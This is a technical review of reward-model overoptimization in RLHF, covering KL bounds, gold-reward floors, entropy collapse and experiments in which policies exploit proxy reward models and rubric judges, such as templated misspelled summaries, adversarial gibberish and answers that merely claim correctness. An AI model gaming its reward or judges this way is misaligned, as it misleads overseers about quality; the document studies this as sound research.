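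Besides the bound log n − (n − 1)/n, Beirami and colleagues prove one that depends on the probability p of the response that best-of-n selects. The KL is at most the average of

log((1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p).

When n is much smaller than 1/p, this is close to log n. When n is much larger, it approaches log(1/p), the surprisal of the response. If every response that best-of-n returned had a probability of 1 percent, its KL would never exceed about 4.6 nats, however many samples it drew. With unlimited samples, it would always return the response with the highest proxy score, and its KL would equal the surprisal of that response.

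Methods that reweight a fixed set of samples have the same problem. Aouad and colleagues tested exponential tilting by assigning new weights to 8,192 responses per prompt. Each response starts with a weight of 1/8,192, so no reweighting can bring the KL above log 8,192, or about 9.0 nats.

A quadratic curve for best-of-n that peaks at 4 nats with a height of 0.6 (again illustrative) returns to its starting level at 16 nats. Reaching that point takes 24 million samples per prompt, or about 1,350 GPU-hours at the same speed. A well-funded group could do this for a few prompts, but nobody could reach the large losses that the formula predicts at 40 nats and beyond.

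Methods that do not rely on sampling from the initial policy can reach much higher KL. Finding the 133-token string by sampling from Llama 2 would take about 10⁵⁸² samples. Kwa and colleagues found it with a search that uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, and their searches took 8 hours in total on one GPU. Reinforcement learning can also reach very high KL.

### The lowest possible gold reward

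How far gold reward can fall depends on the scoring method. A win rate cannot go below zero, so a model that starts by winning 40 percent of its comparisons can lose at most 40 percentage points. If people instead rate answers from 1 to 7, and the initial policy's ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the lowest possible average is 3.3 standard deviations below the start. The logarithmic example reaches that limit at about 670 nats.

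A gold reward model's last layer outputs a single number with no preset limits. The model's scores still have a minimum and a maximum, because its limited context length allows only finitely many inputs. Gao and colleagues do not report the lowest score their gold model can give, and finding it would take a search like the one for the 133-token string.

The table shows where the two illustrative curves would meet a few possible floors.

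| Lowest possible gold reward (standard deviations) | Logarithmic curve, peak 1 at 25 nats | Quadratic curve, peak 0.6 at 4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 470 nats | 38 nats |
| −5 | 940 nats | 66 nats |
| −10 | 1,870 nats | 108 nats |

With a floor of −5, the logarithmic formula is false beyond about 940 nats, so no policy can score as low as it predicts for 2,500 or 25,000 nats. The real curve would have to depart from the formula before 940 nats, because gold reward is an average and can equal the floor only if every response to every prompt gets the worst possible score. Gold reward could also level off far above the floor, for example at the gold reward of the responses that the proxy ranks highest.

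How rare a response with a score of −5 is depends on how the scores are distributed. If the initial policy's gold scores are normal, about one in 3.5 million of its responses scores that low, and a policy that produced only those responses would have a KL of about 15 nats.

Gao and colleagues' gold reward therefore cannot fall without limit, although they inferred an unbounded loss from their formulas. The harm a response causes may have no such limit. On a rating scale, a useless answer and a dangerous one both get the lowest score, so they would look the same on the curve.

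### Losses that are too large for their KL

Even without a floor, the σ√(2K) limit on gains also applies to losses, provided that very low scores are rare enough under the initial policy. Specifically, the average of e^(−tR) under the initial policy must be at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every positive t, where R is the gold reward minus its average. Normally distributed scores satisfy this with equality, and distributions that satisfy it are called sub-Gaussian. Mroueh derives the same σ√(2K) limit under the sub-Gaussian assumption.

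With σ = 1, the quadratic example is R = 0.6d − 0.15d². Its loss reaches the limit when

0.15d² − 0.6d = √2 · d,

which gives d = 13.4, or a KL of 180 nats. Beyond this point, the formula predicts larger losses than any policy could have at that KL, whether it was trained to maximize the proxy or deliberately trained to write bad answers. The same happens to every quadratic curve with a positive β, because its loss eventually grows in proportion to KL while the limit grows like the square root.

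The logarithmic example crosses the limit at a much larger d. Its loss per unit of d is 0.2 log d − 0.52, which reaches √2 only at d = 16,000, where the KL is about 2.6 × 10⁸ nats and the predicted loss is over 22,000 standard deviations. The inequality never matters in practice for this curve, because the curve reaches both the KL ceiling and the lowest score at much smaller d.

By the same inequality, a given loss requires a KL of at least half the square of the loss. An average gold reward of −5 requires at least 12.5 nats, and −13 requires at least about 85. The logarithmic example predicts −13 only at 2,500 nats, which is a slow decline by comparison. A policy aimed directly at bad responses could lose as much with about a thirtieth of the KL.

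The sub-Gaussian assumption is doubtful for losses because Aouad and colleagues saw a skew toward low scores, and Kwa and colleagues found the same skew in Starling's scores for Llama's responses. If low scores followed an exponential distribution, with a chance of e^(−t) of falling more than t below some point, a policy restricted to those responses would have a KL of t nats and a loss of at least t. Losses could then grow in proportion to KL, as the quadratic form predicts, until they reached the lowest score. Whether the quadratic curve fails at 180 nats therefore depends on how often the initial policy writes terrible answers, but a floor of −5 rules out the curve beyond 66 nats however rare or common those answers are.

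### Which predictions a policy could meet

With reinforcement learning, gold reward can peak, return to its starting level (the zero crossing) and fall moderately below it while the policy still produces ordinary text. In the 200-token example, a policy that has lost nearly all of its randomness can reach the zero crossing at 185 nats and still write typical sentences. Reaching 250 nats, ten times the peak KL, requires an average surprisal of at least 1.25 nats per token, which is only slightly unusual. Gold reward can also level off, and at some KL it must. Best-of-n can reach its peak and, with a very large number of samples, its zero crossing.

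For short responses, the larger losses are possible only with degenerate text. On 200 tokens, 940 nats requires an average surprisal of at least 4.7 nats per token, or a typical token probability of about 1 in 110. Reaching 2,500 nats requires 12.5 nats per token, more than in the string that Kwa and colleagues found by search. The gold model's scores become unreliable on such text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave random tokens an average score of −3.4, reference answers +17.5 and gibberish optimized against it as much as +43.8. Responses of several thousand tokens can reach the same KL with readable text, but a curve fitted to short answers does not reliably predict their gold reward.

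A KL of 25,000 nats, a thousand times the peak KL, is impossible on 200 tokens, since each token would typically need a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴ under the initial policy. A response of 10,000 tokens could reach that KL at 2.5 nats per token, but a gold reward of −78 would still be below any plausible lowest score, as would the quadratic form's loss of 937 times the peak height. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁷⁴ samples to reach even a hundred times the peak KL in the example. Gains are limited too. A pure square-root law that passes through 1 at 25 nats reaches +5 at 625 nats, and it has to stop there if +5 is the gold model's highest possible score.

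## Experiments that pushed policies far past the peak

Several groups have pushed policies well past the peak. The earliest did so two years before Gao and colleagues published their formulas.

### Summaries at 250 nats

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained the initial policy on the posters' own summaries and the reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. To test how far they could optimize against an early version of this reward model, they trained a series of policies with PPO, each with a different KL penalty. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the initial policy, and the furthest reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

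People liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after stronger optimization, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

The task allowed fewer than 48 tokens per summary. KL cannot exceed the average surprisal, so a KL of 250 nats requires an average of at least 5.2 nats per token, or a typical token probability of about 1 in 180. If half the tokens were ordinary, at 1 nat each, the other half would need 9.4 nats each, or a probability of about 1 in 12,000.

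Nearly every summary in the published samples follows one template, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something despite a reasonable compromise, with bad effects "thoghtwise", and the writer begs for help at the end ("pls halp"). The initial policy would rarely produce such misspellings and missing words. Stiennon and colleagues remark that the samples still keep the rough gist of the posts. For example, a summary of a post about a broken fridge mentions the fridge and the landlord.

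Tests of the team's later reward models suggest that the policy may have produced the template by exaggerating two small biases its reward model already had. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end about two times in three. It also preferred improvements that made a summary shorter only 64 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people. The overoptimized summaries show both tendencies, since they are long and end with a plea for help.

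If gold reward in summarization peaks at about 10 nats, as OpenAI reported, this policy, at 250 nats, is at 25 times the peak KL. At that distance, the logarithmic form predicts a gold reward below the initial policy's by 3 times the peak gain, and the quadratic form by 15 times. If, for illustration, the initial policy won 40 percent of its comparisons and the best policy 50 percent, then on the log-odds scale the logarithmic form predicts a win rate of 16 percent at 250 nats, and the quadratic form 0.15 percent. Human labellers could easily distinguish these two win rates. Stiennon and colleagues did not fit a formula to their preference curve, but judging by the samples, the policy at 250 nats was almost certainly worse than the initial policy.

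They also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, which corresponds to a KL of 6.6 nats. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had a higher KL. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with a gold reward model. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level when the team optimized ROUGE, a standard score that counts words shared with a reference summary, than when it optimized any of the reward models.

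### When the proxy misjudges the best responses

Measurements at high KL are noisy, but in a simple enough model the whole curve can be calculated. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for several kinds of proxy error. They describe each response by its true rank among the initial policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The policy's win rate against the initial policy is then the average true rank of its responses, which starts at 0.5.

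The proxy ranks the same responses in a different order, set by a fixed rule. The policy uses exponential tilting, which weights each response by e^(u/β), where u is the response's proxy rank and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The proxy ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the rule, so KL depends only on β. The win rate is the average true rank of the responses under these weights.

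The table evaluates their formula for several rules. The last column uses a rule that is not among theirs, where the proxy ranks the worst 1 percent of responses as the best and orders the rest correctly.

| KL (nats) | Correct proxy | Top 10% in reverse order | Top 50% in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order | Worst 1% ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
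| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At a KL divergence of 4 nats, a proxy that ranks the top 10 percent of responses correctly but misorders the rest is nearly as good as a perfect one. Errors among the top responses do much more damage, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from these errors. They describe the win rate as collapsing at large KL when the proxy makes such errors.

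Their formula also sets a floor for the collapse. With enough optimization, the policy always returns the response that the proxy ranks first. If the proxy reverses the order of the top share c, that response has a true rank of 1 − c, and at a KL of K nats the win rate is approximately

1 − c + e^(−(K+1)).

The curve's distance from its floor shrinks by a factor of 2.7 with each additional nat, so it is practically flat by 8 nats and would remain so at 8,000.

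Neither fitted form matches the true win rate far past the peak. With the top half in reverse order, the win rate peaks at 0.63 at about 0.6 nats and is back at its starting value of 0.50 at 8 nats. At 8 nats, a logarithmic curve with the same peak gives 0.35, and a quadratic one gives −0.33, which is impossible for a win rate.

Reversing the top of the order lowers the win rate below its starting level only if c is more than one half. If c is more than about 0.79, the win rate falls from the start and there is no peak. A large rise followed by a deep fall requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy ranking a few terrible responses first, as in the last column.

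The calculation assumes that the proxy gives the same score to all responses of equal quality, but a real reward model's errors vary among such responses. True rank also doesn't measure how bad a response is, so a policy's win rate could go no lower than 0 even if it learned to write something worse than anything the initial policy ever wrote.

### Reinforcement learning against learned reward models

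Gold scores from a reward model can fall further than win rates. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, gold reward under a single proxy was clearly declining before their KL estimate reached 150, where most of their plots end.

Coste and colleagues estimated the KL as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the two policies, because the plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can come out negative in a sample. The two averages agree for small changes in the policy but can differ greatly for large ones. If every response had a log-ratio of 20, the KL would be 20 nats and their formula would give 200.

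The formula takes half the average squared log-ratio, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. If the formula was applied to whole responses, a reading of 150 therefore means a true KL of at most 17 nats. If it was applied to single tokens and the results were added up, the error could go either way, since a token with a log-ratio of 1 counts as half a nat and one with a log-ratio of 10 counts as 50. The horizontal axis could be wrong by a factor of ten, which matters a great deal when comparing these curves with the fitted forms.

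"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested ensembles of five reward models, which either lower the reward when the models disagree or use the lowest of the five scores. Coste and colleagues extended one experiment from 3,000 to 10,000 PPO steps, and gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its best level. They write that this would seem to hold "no matter how far the model is optimized". However, these runs included a KL penalty of 0.01, and Gao and colleagues found that a sufficient penalty makes KL level off. The longer run shows that an ensemble combined with a KL penalty is stable over time, but it may not have reached a much higher KL.

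The overoptimized answers in this experiment look very different from the summaries at 250 nats. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model names the right one, then repeatedly says, in almost the same words, that the airport is a major hub and popular with travellers. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, a language model usually assigns high probability to more repetition, so this kind of failure probably adds few nats per token. Two policies can therefore both be past their peaks at very different KL values.

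Wolf and colleagues used a similar set-up, with eight random seeds for most methods. They sorted all measurements by KL and averaged the gold scores within each range. If their zero marks the initial policy's level, as it does for Gao and colleagues, the first-round zero crossing at about 200 nats implies a peak at about 27 nats under the logarithmic form and 50 under the quadratic form. They may also have used the same KL estimate as Coste and colleagues, in which case the true values would differ.

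Average gold scores stayed positive in later rounds, but the proxy still drifted away from the gold model. Wolf and colleagues measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold scores differed after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the difference first shrank and then grew again at high KL, growing fastest in the first round.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports 15 epochs of PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, scored by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under standard PPO, gold reward rose and then fell along a concave curve, so the decline had not begun to level off. On a linear KL axis, the logarithmic form is also concave until it crosses zero, and it curves the other way only after that. The result therefore fits the formula but does not test it in the far range.

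KL alone may not determine gold reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for random outputs. With Pythia policies of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, KL grew without an immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized at similar KL values. If that is right, a curve of gold reward against KL fitted to one policy size could be badly wrong for another.

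In the 1-billion and 6.9-billion runs, KL grew roughly linearly with training time, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it grow with the square of the number of steps. A thousandfold increase in KL would take a thousand times as many steps at a linear rate, compared with about 32 times as many at a quadratic rate.

### Reinforcement learning against rubrics

Many recent experiments replace the reward model with a rubric. A language model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. These experiments plot quality against training steps or compare the policy before and after training, so their results cannot be placed on a KL axis, but they do show whether quality rises or falls under long optimization.

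Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on health and finance questions for longer than usual. With simple rubrics, its win rate against a stronger Qwen model peaked early and then fell rapidly. With rubrics refined by comparing several excellent answers, the decline began only late in training. The untrained model won 10.8 percent of the health comparisons and 5.8 percent of the finance comparisons. The finance win rate could therefore fall at most 5.8 points below its starting level, and the curve would have to flatten at zero even if the answers kept getting worse.

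Two other experiments found policies that ended up worse than they began. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. In the science run that came closest to parity, the trained model won 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons. On the log-odds scale, these deficits are about 1.3 and 0.5 points, much smaller than the −13 that the logarithmic form gives at a hundred times the peak KL. The most likely reason is that the runs stopped much earlier.

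*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in medical consultations, for two model sizes and every random seed. The trained models covered more of the rubric's points than the untrained ones but did worse on physician-written criteria not used in training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that answered questions by searching and earned points for searching often, citing sources and following a format. Its training reward was about 0.50 while the share of held-out questions it answered exactly fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Doubling the maximum length of its answers did not prevent another collapse.

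The results of these runs depend on which judge stands in for the truth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure for scoring a policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge could shift a curve up or down but could not make one curve rise while the other falls. That is correct, but a judge's bias can grow during training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that a different judge failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half after it. The damage appeared smaller when the evaluating judge had more in common with the training judge.

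The same could happen to a gold reward model. If it shares some of the proxy's weaknesses, it will score the policy's strangest outputs too highly, and gold reward will seem to level off while true quality keeps falling.

Quality can also level off because the proxy has a maximum score. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2 percent of cases. The rubric then provides no training signal on those prompts, so optimization nearly stops, apart from terms such as a length penalty. The marks were also too generous. Many responses earned credit merely by claiming to be correct, and when a stricter judge had to quote evidence for each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. If a policy reaches full marks early, its quality can stay flat for the rest of training, but this is not evidence of how more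 KL would affect quality under a reward without a maximum.

### What a direct test would take

Stiennon, Coste, Wolf and their colleagues all published curves that extend past the peak, but none of them fitted the logarithmic or quadratic form to those curves. The policy at 250 nats is the best candidate for a measurement at more than ten times the peak KL, but it is only one point, on a scale that cannot go below zero.

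A proper test of the two forms looks feasible. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, each seed took about 35 hours on a single GPU for four rounds of training, and about 18 more hours to score the results with the gold model. One long round without a KL penalty should push the policy far past a peak at 25 nats. At 250 nats, the two forms' predictions differ by about three times the peak gain, so even a noisy measurement would distinguish them.

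The test would need a KL estimate that stays accurate for large changes and a gold score that has room to fall. To go much further, it would also need longer answers, because responses in that experiment were limited to 256 tokens, which is too short to reach 2,500 nats with readable text.

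## Entropy collapse and the far range of the curve

A longer run may never reach the far range, because reinforcement learning usually makes a policy less random as training continues. The policy's entropy can fall to near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy stopped improving in later rounds even though each round had a fresh reward model, and they attributed this to falling entropy. Neither fitted form accounts for entropy.

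Most of the evidence on entropy collapse comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. These runs have no learned proxy, so they can show how a policy degenerates under long optimization but not a gap between proxy and gold reward. *EntroPIC* (2025) describes such training as nearly immune to overfitting and argues that the performance ceiling depends largely on how well entropy is controlled. A policy trained against a learned reward model can lose entropy in the same way, in addition to any problems caused by the proxy's errors.

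### Why training lowers entropy

Most of these studies report entropy per token, averaged over many responses. At each position in a response, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the probabilities of the next token. When a training update changes the logits slightly, the entropy H at that position changes by about

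ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is a token's current probability, Δz is the change in its logit, and the covariance weights each token by π. Entropy falls when the update mostly raises tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. Raising the likelier token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.01 nats, and raising the other token's logit by 0.1 increases it by about as much.

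The direction therefore depends on which tokens training rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Updates raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that in simplified versions of such algorithms, a token's logit changes in proportion to its advantage or, in one version, to its advantage times its probability.

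A model with some skill tends to assign a higher probability to correct responses than to wrong ones, so the positive advantages go mostly to likely tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that responses with positive advantages had a higher average log-probability than those with negative ones throughout the training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. This explains why entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group average zero. Each update also makes the favoured responses more common in the next batch, where training reinforces them again.

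The covariance formula assumes small updates and treats every logit as a separate parameter, although a neural network's logits share parameters. It still predicts well. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs and found that the formula gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median relative error of 12.7 percent. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance shrinks during training but stays positive, so entropy keeps falling, but more slowly.

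Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective counteracts entropy collapse. A policy's average reward is a weighted average of the rewards of individual responses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best response. Unless several responses tie for best, the optimal policy is therefore deterministic. With a penalty, the optimum is exponential tilting, which leaves some probability on every response. Many recent recipes leave the penalty out, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their runs. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, dropped it because it held back improvement late in training.

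Training can also stop before it reaches that optimum. If all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy update. With eight samples and a reward of 1 or 0, this happens 43 percent of the time when the policy is right 90 percent of the time, and 92 percent of the time when it is right 99 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues discard such prompts, as do He and colleagues, who point out that any entropy or KL term in the objective still acts on them. With no reward signal to balance it, that term gains relative weight and can make training unstable.

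A learned reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare until the responses are identical. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so with two responses it gives the same advantages for scores of 0.80 and 0.78 as for 0.80 and 0.30. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent on graded scores from a language model judge and skipped the division to avoid amplifying small fluctuations in those scores. Under plain GRPO, a policy could keep sharpening on meaningless differences in proxy score until its samples were all the same.

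Most of the fall in entropy happens early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90 percent.

### Where a collapsing policy can end up

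KL equals average surprisal minus entropy, so a policy that loses entropy gains KL even if its text stays as probable as before under the initial policy. The effect on gold reward depends on the text the policy settles on. Suppose the earlier 200-token example has a logarithmic curve that peaks at 25 nats after 1,000 steps, and that d grows in proportion to the number of steps.

If the policy settles on typical text, its KL stops rising after about 2,800 steps, near the ceiling of 200 nats for such text. All its samples are then identical, so the advantages are zero and gold reward stops changing. The gold-reward curve therefore ends near 200 nats when plotted against KL and goes flat when plotted against steps, while the logarithmic form keeps falling.

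Gold reward can also level off well above the fitted curve, because much of the KL from lost randomness doesn't affect quality. Suppose a policy first restricts itself to the 0.1% of responses that the proxy ranks highest, for a KL of 6.9 nats. For each prompt, it then picks one of these responses at random and always gives that one. Its KL rises to roughly 200 nats, but its average gold reward over many prompts stays the same. Under the logarithmic form, it would lose its entire gain in gold reward over the same distance.

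Runs with verifiable rewards usually seem to end this way. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and found that the early loss of entropy came mainly from wrong responses. Garbled or repetitive text, mixed-language answers and badly formatted answers became rarer. Once performance levelled off, an update changed the probability of more than 99 percent of tokens by less than 0.06.

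The same group's longer report, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with the model it started from, using 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. The trained model's answers were much less varied, and it was no more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. The report concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens solution paths that were already probable. Neither study measured KL, so the link to the 200-nat ceiling is an inference.

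Sharpening can help even without an outside signal. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains a model with its own negative entropy as the only reward and reports better reasoning. But any policy that always writes the same text, right or wrong, gets the maximum reward of zero. The reward can therefore be useful early in training yet carry no information about quality at its maximum.

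With a learned reward model, the outcome can be worse because the policy can settle on unusual text that the proxy overrates. The policy's KL then approaches the surprisal of that text, which is 2,300 nats for the least probable text in the earlier example, and gold reward falls close to its lowest possible value. The misspelled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected at 250 nats are probably an early stage of this collapse.

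Before the policy collapses completely, the curve need not look logarithmic. Suppose a policy gives one overrated string in a share w of its responses and otherwise behaves like the initial policy. Its KL is about w times the string's surprisal, and its gold reward is w times the string's gold reward, so gold reward plotted against KL is a straight line. If the string is the 133-token one from Kwa and colleagues, with a surprisal of 1,340 nats, and its gold reward is −5, the line passes through −0.5 at 134 nats and −2.5 at 670 nats, and ends at −5 at 1,340 nats. The logarithmic example gives +0.4, −3.3 and −7.3 at the same points.

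A policy can only reinforce text that it samples, so it can reach very improbable text only through a series of changes, each of which is fairly likely at the time. Early entropy collapse makes this harder, because the policy stops trying variations. A policy that collapses quickly is therefore more likely to end on typical text and has fewer chances to find the proxy's errors.

Other runs end when the policy loses coherence and its outputs grow to the length limit. Yu and colleagues saw this with Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that protects entropy by blocking some of the updates to tokens with a high covariance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent, a single problem, at step 4,000. The share of responses with an answer in the required box dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.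 Accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run, far below the untrained model's 36.0 percent. (The paper's results table gives 72.8 percent for the checkpoint at step 3,600, so the size of the drop is uncertain by 12 points.)

Almost every response failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely took effect. This made recovery unlikely, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself. The reward came from a program that checked the answers, so a policy can fall below its starting level even without a flawed proxy.

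Incoherent text doesn't always have low entropy, and its KL depends heavily on its length. If each token has a surprisal of 6 nats under the initial policy and an entropy of 4 under the trained one, the KL is 2 nats per token, or 400 nats for 200 tokens and 4,000 nats for 2,000 tokens. Such a policy can cross much of the far range in a few hundred steps, while its gold reward drops to the level that incoherent text earns and stays there. The logarithmic form predicts a much more gradual decline. If step 3,600 had been the peak of a logarithmic curve, the policy would have lost 0.6 percent of its gain by step 4,000.

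The table applies all this to the running example under four assumptions: gold reward follows the logarithmic form until a limit applies, the lowest possible gold reward is −5, the unusual text has the 2,300-nat surprisal described above, and the incoherent policy breaks down at step 3,600.

| Training step | Logarithmic form | Settles on typical text | Settles on unusual text | Loses coherence |
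|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 5,000 | −3.0 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −5 |
| 10,000 | −13 | −0.1 | −5 | −5 |
| 30,000 | −72 | −0.1 | −5 | −5 |

### A law that ends at zero entropy

Cui and colleagues propose a formula with a finite end. They plotted accuracy on held-out problems against entropy and fitted

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

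where R is accuracy, H is the entropy per token, and a and b are constants. As H falls, R rises. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the highest value the formula allows is b − a.

With only two constants, the formula fit curves of more than 200 points each for every model they trained. In a test on the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, as Gao and colleagues' constants do with proxy size.

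Most of the gain comes from the first part of the drop in entropy. A model that starts at 0.5 nats per token has made 56 percent of its possible gain when its entropy reaches 0.25 nats, and 92 percent when it reaches 0.05 nats.

The law can also be written in terms of KL if the policy keeps to typical text. Its surprisal per token then stays at the starting entropy H₀, and its KL is K = T(H₀ − H) for responses of T tokens. Substituting for H gives

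R = b − a·exp(H₀ − K/T).

This curve rises until it ends at K = T·H₀. In the 200-token example, the policy has made 19 percent of its gain at 25 nats, 62 percent at 100 nats and all of it at 200 nats. The logarithmic example has lost its whole gain by 200 nats.

The two curves describe different experiments, since the runs behind the law had no proxy to overoptimize. They also need different amounts of extrapolation. Entropy in the law's runs fell nearly to zero, so b − a, the law's value at zero entropy, lies just beyond the last measured points. The logarithmic form must be extrapolated over a tenfold or hundredfold increase in KL to reach its far-range predictions.

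However, b − a limits what more training can achieve only if every gain in performance reduces entropy. Cui and colleagues state the law for training without entropy or KL regularization, and they doubt it is universal because other groups have seen different patterns.

### Better performance without lower entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a policy can improve while its entropy stays constant. They measured the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 training prompts, then trained it with GRPO, adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that initial level. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, whose accuracy had levelled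 off after its entropy collapsed. Under the law of Cui and colleagues, constant entropy would have meant constant accuracy.

Entropy was also a poor predictor across tasks. The law implies a strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy on every task. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but the correlations on five mathematics benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.42. On a test of instruction following, the correlation was 0.63, so higher entropy tended to go with higher accuracy.

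Another method from Cui and colleagues, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where ordinary GRPO levelled off. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 40.6 percent with KL-Cov and 38.6 percent with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2 and 45.8 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The remedies that Cui and colleagues propose thus move a policy off the curve they fitted.

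Low entropy doesn't reliably mean low accuracy either. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same 8,000 problems. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61.0 and 71.0 percent of the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 63.8 and 71.8 percent under GRPO. Across the six methods, the ranking by accuracy did not follow the ranking by entropy. The comparison used one random seed and one model family, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, GTPO kept its accuracy with almost no entropy, while the Clip-Cov policy lost nearly all of its accuracy.

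GTPO did worse on other measures. After GTPO training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 85.6 percent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 92.8 percent for the untrained model. It also kept only 83.7 percent of the untrained model's variety of correct solution strategies, the lowest share of any method at that size. A policy stuck on typical text would show much the same pattern, with good single answers but little improvement from more attempts.

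Yu and colleagues explain the weak link between entropy and accuracy by splitting the entropy of whole responses into parts. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

H(response) = H(correct or wrong) + p · H(response, if correct) + (1 − p) · H(response, if wrong).

The first part is at most 0.69 nats, since it concerns a single yes-or-no outcome. Nearly all the entropy of a long response is in the other two parts. Losing variety among wrong responses does no harm by itself, and losing it among correct ones removes alternatives but doesn't lower accuracy on a single try. In all 12 trained models that Yu and colleagues could compare, entropy per token was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones.

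Raising the share of correct answers from 36 to 71 percent can take as little as 0.25 nats of KL if every prompt starts with the same chance of success. A policy that gets there by collapsing onto one 200-token response per prompt may reach a KL of 200 nats, nearly all of it from dropping alternative responses. Here KL mostly measures lost variety, so a gold-reward curve fitted against it will give little information about quality.

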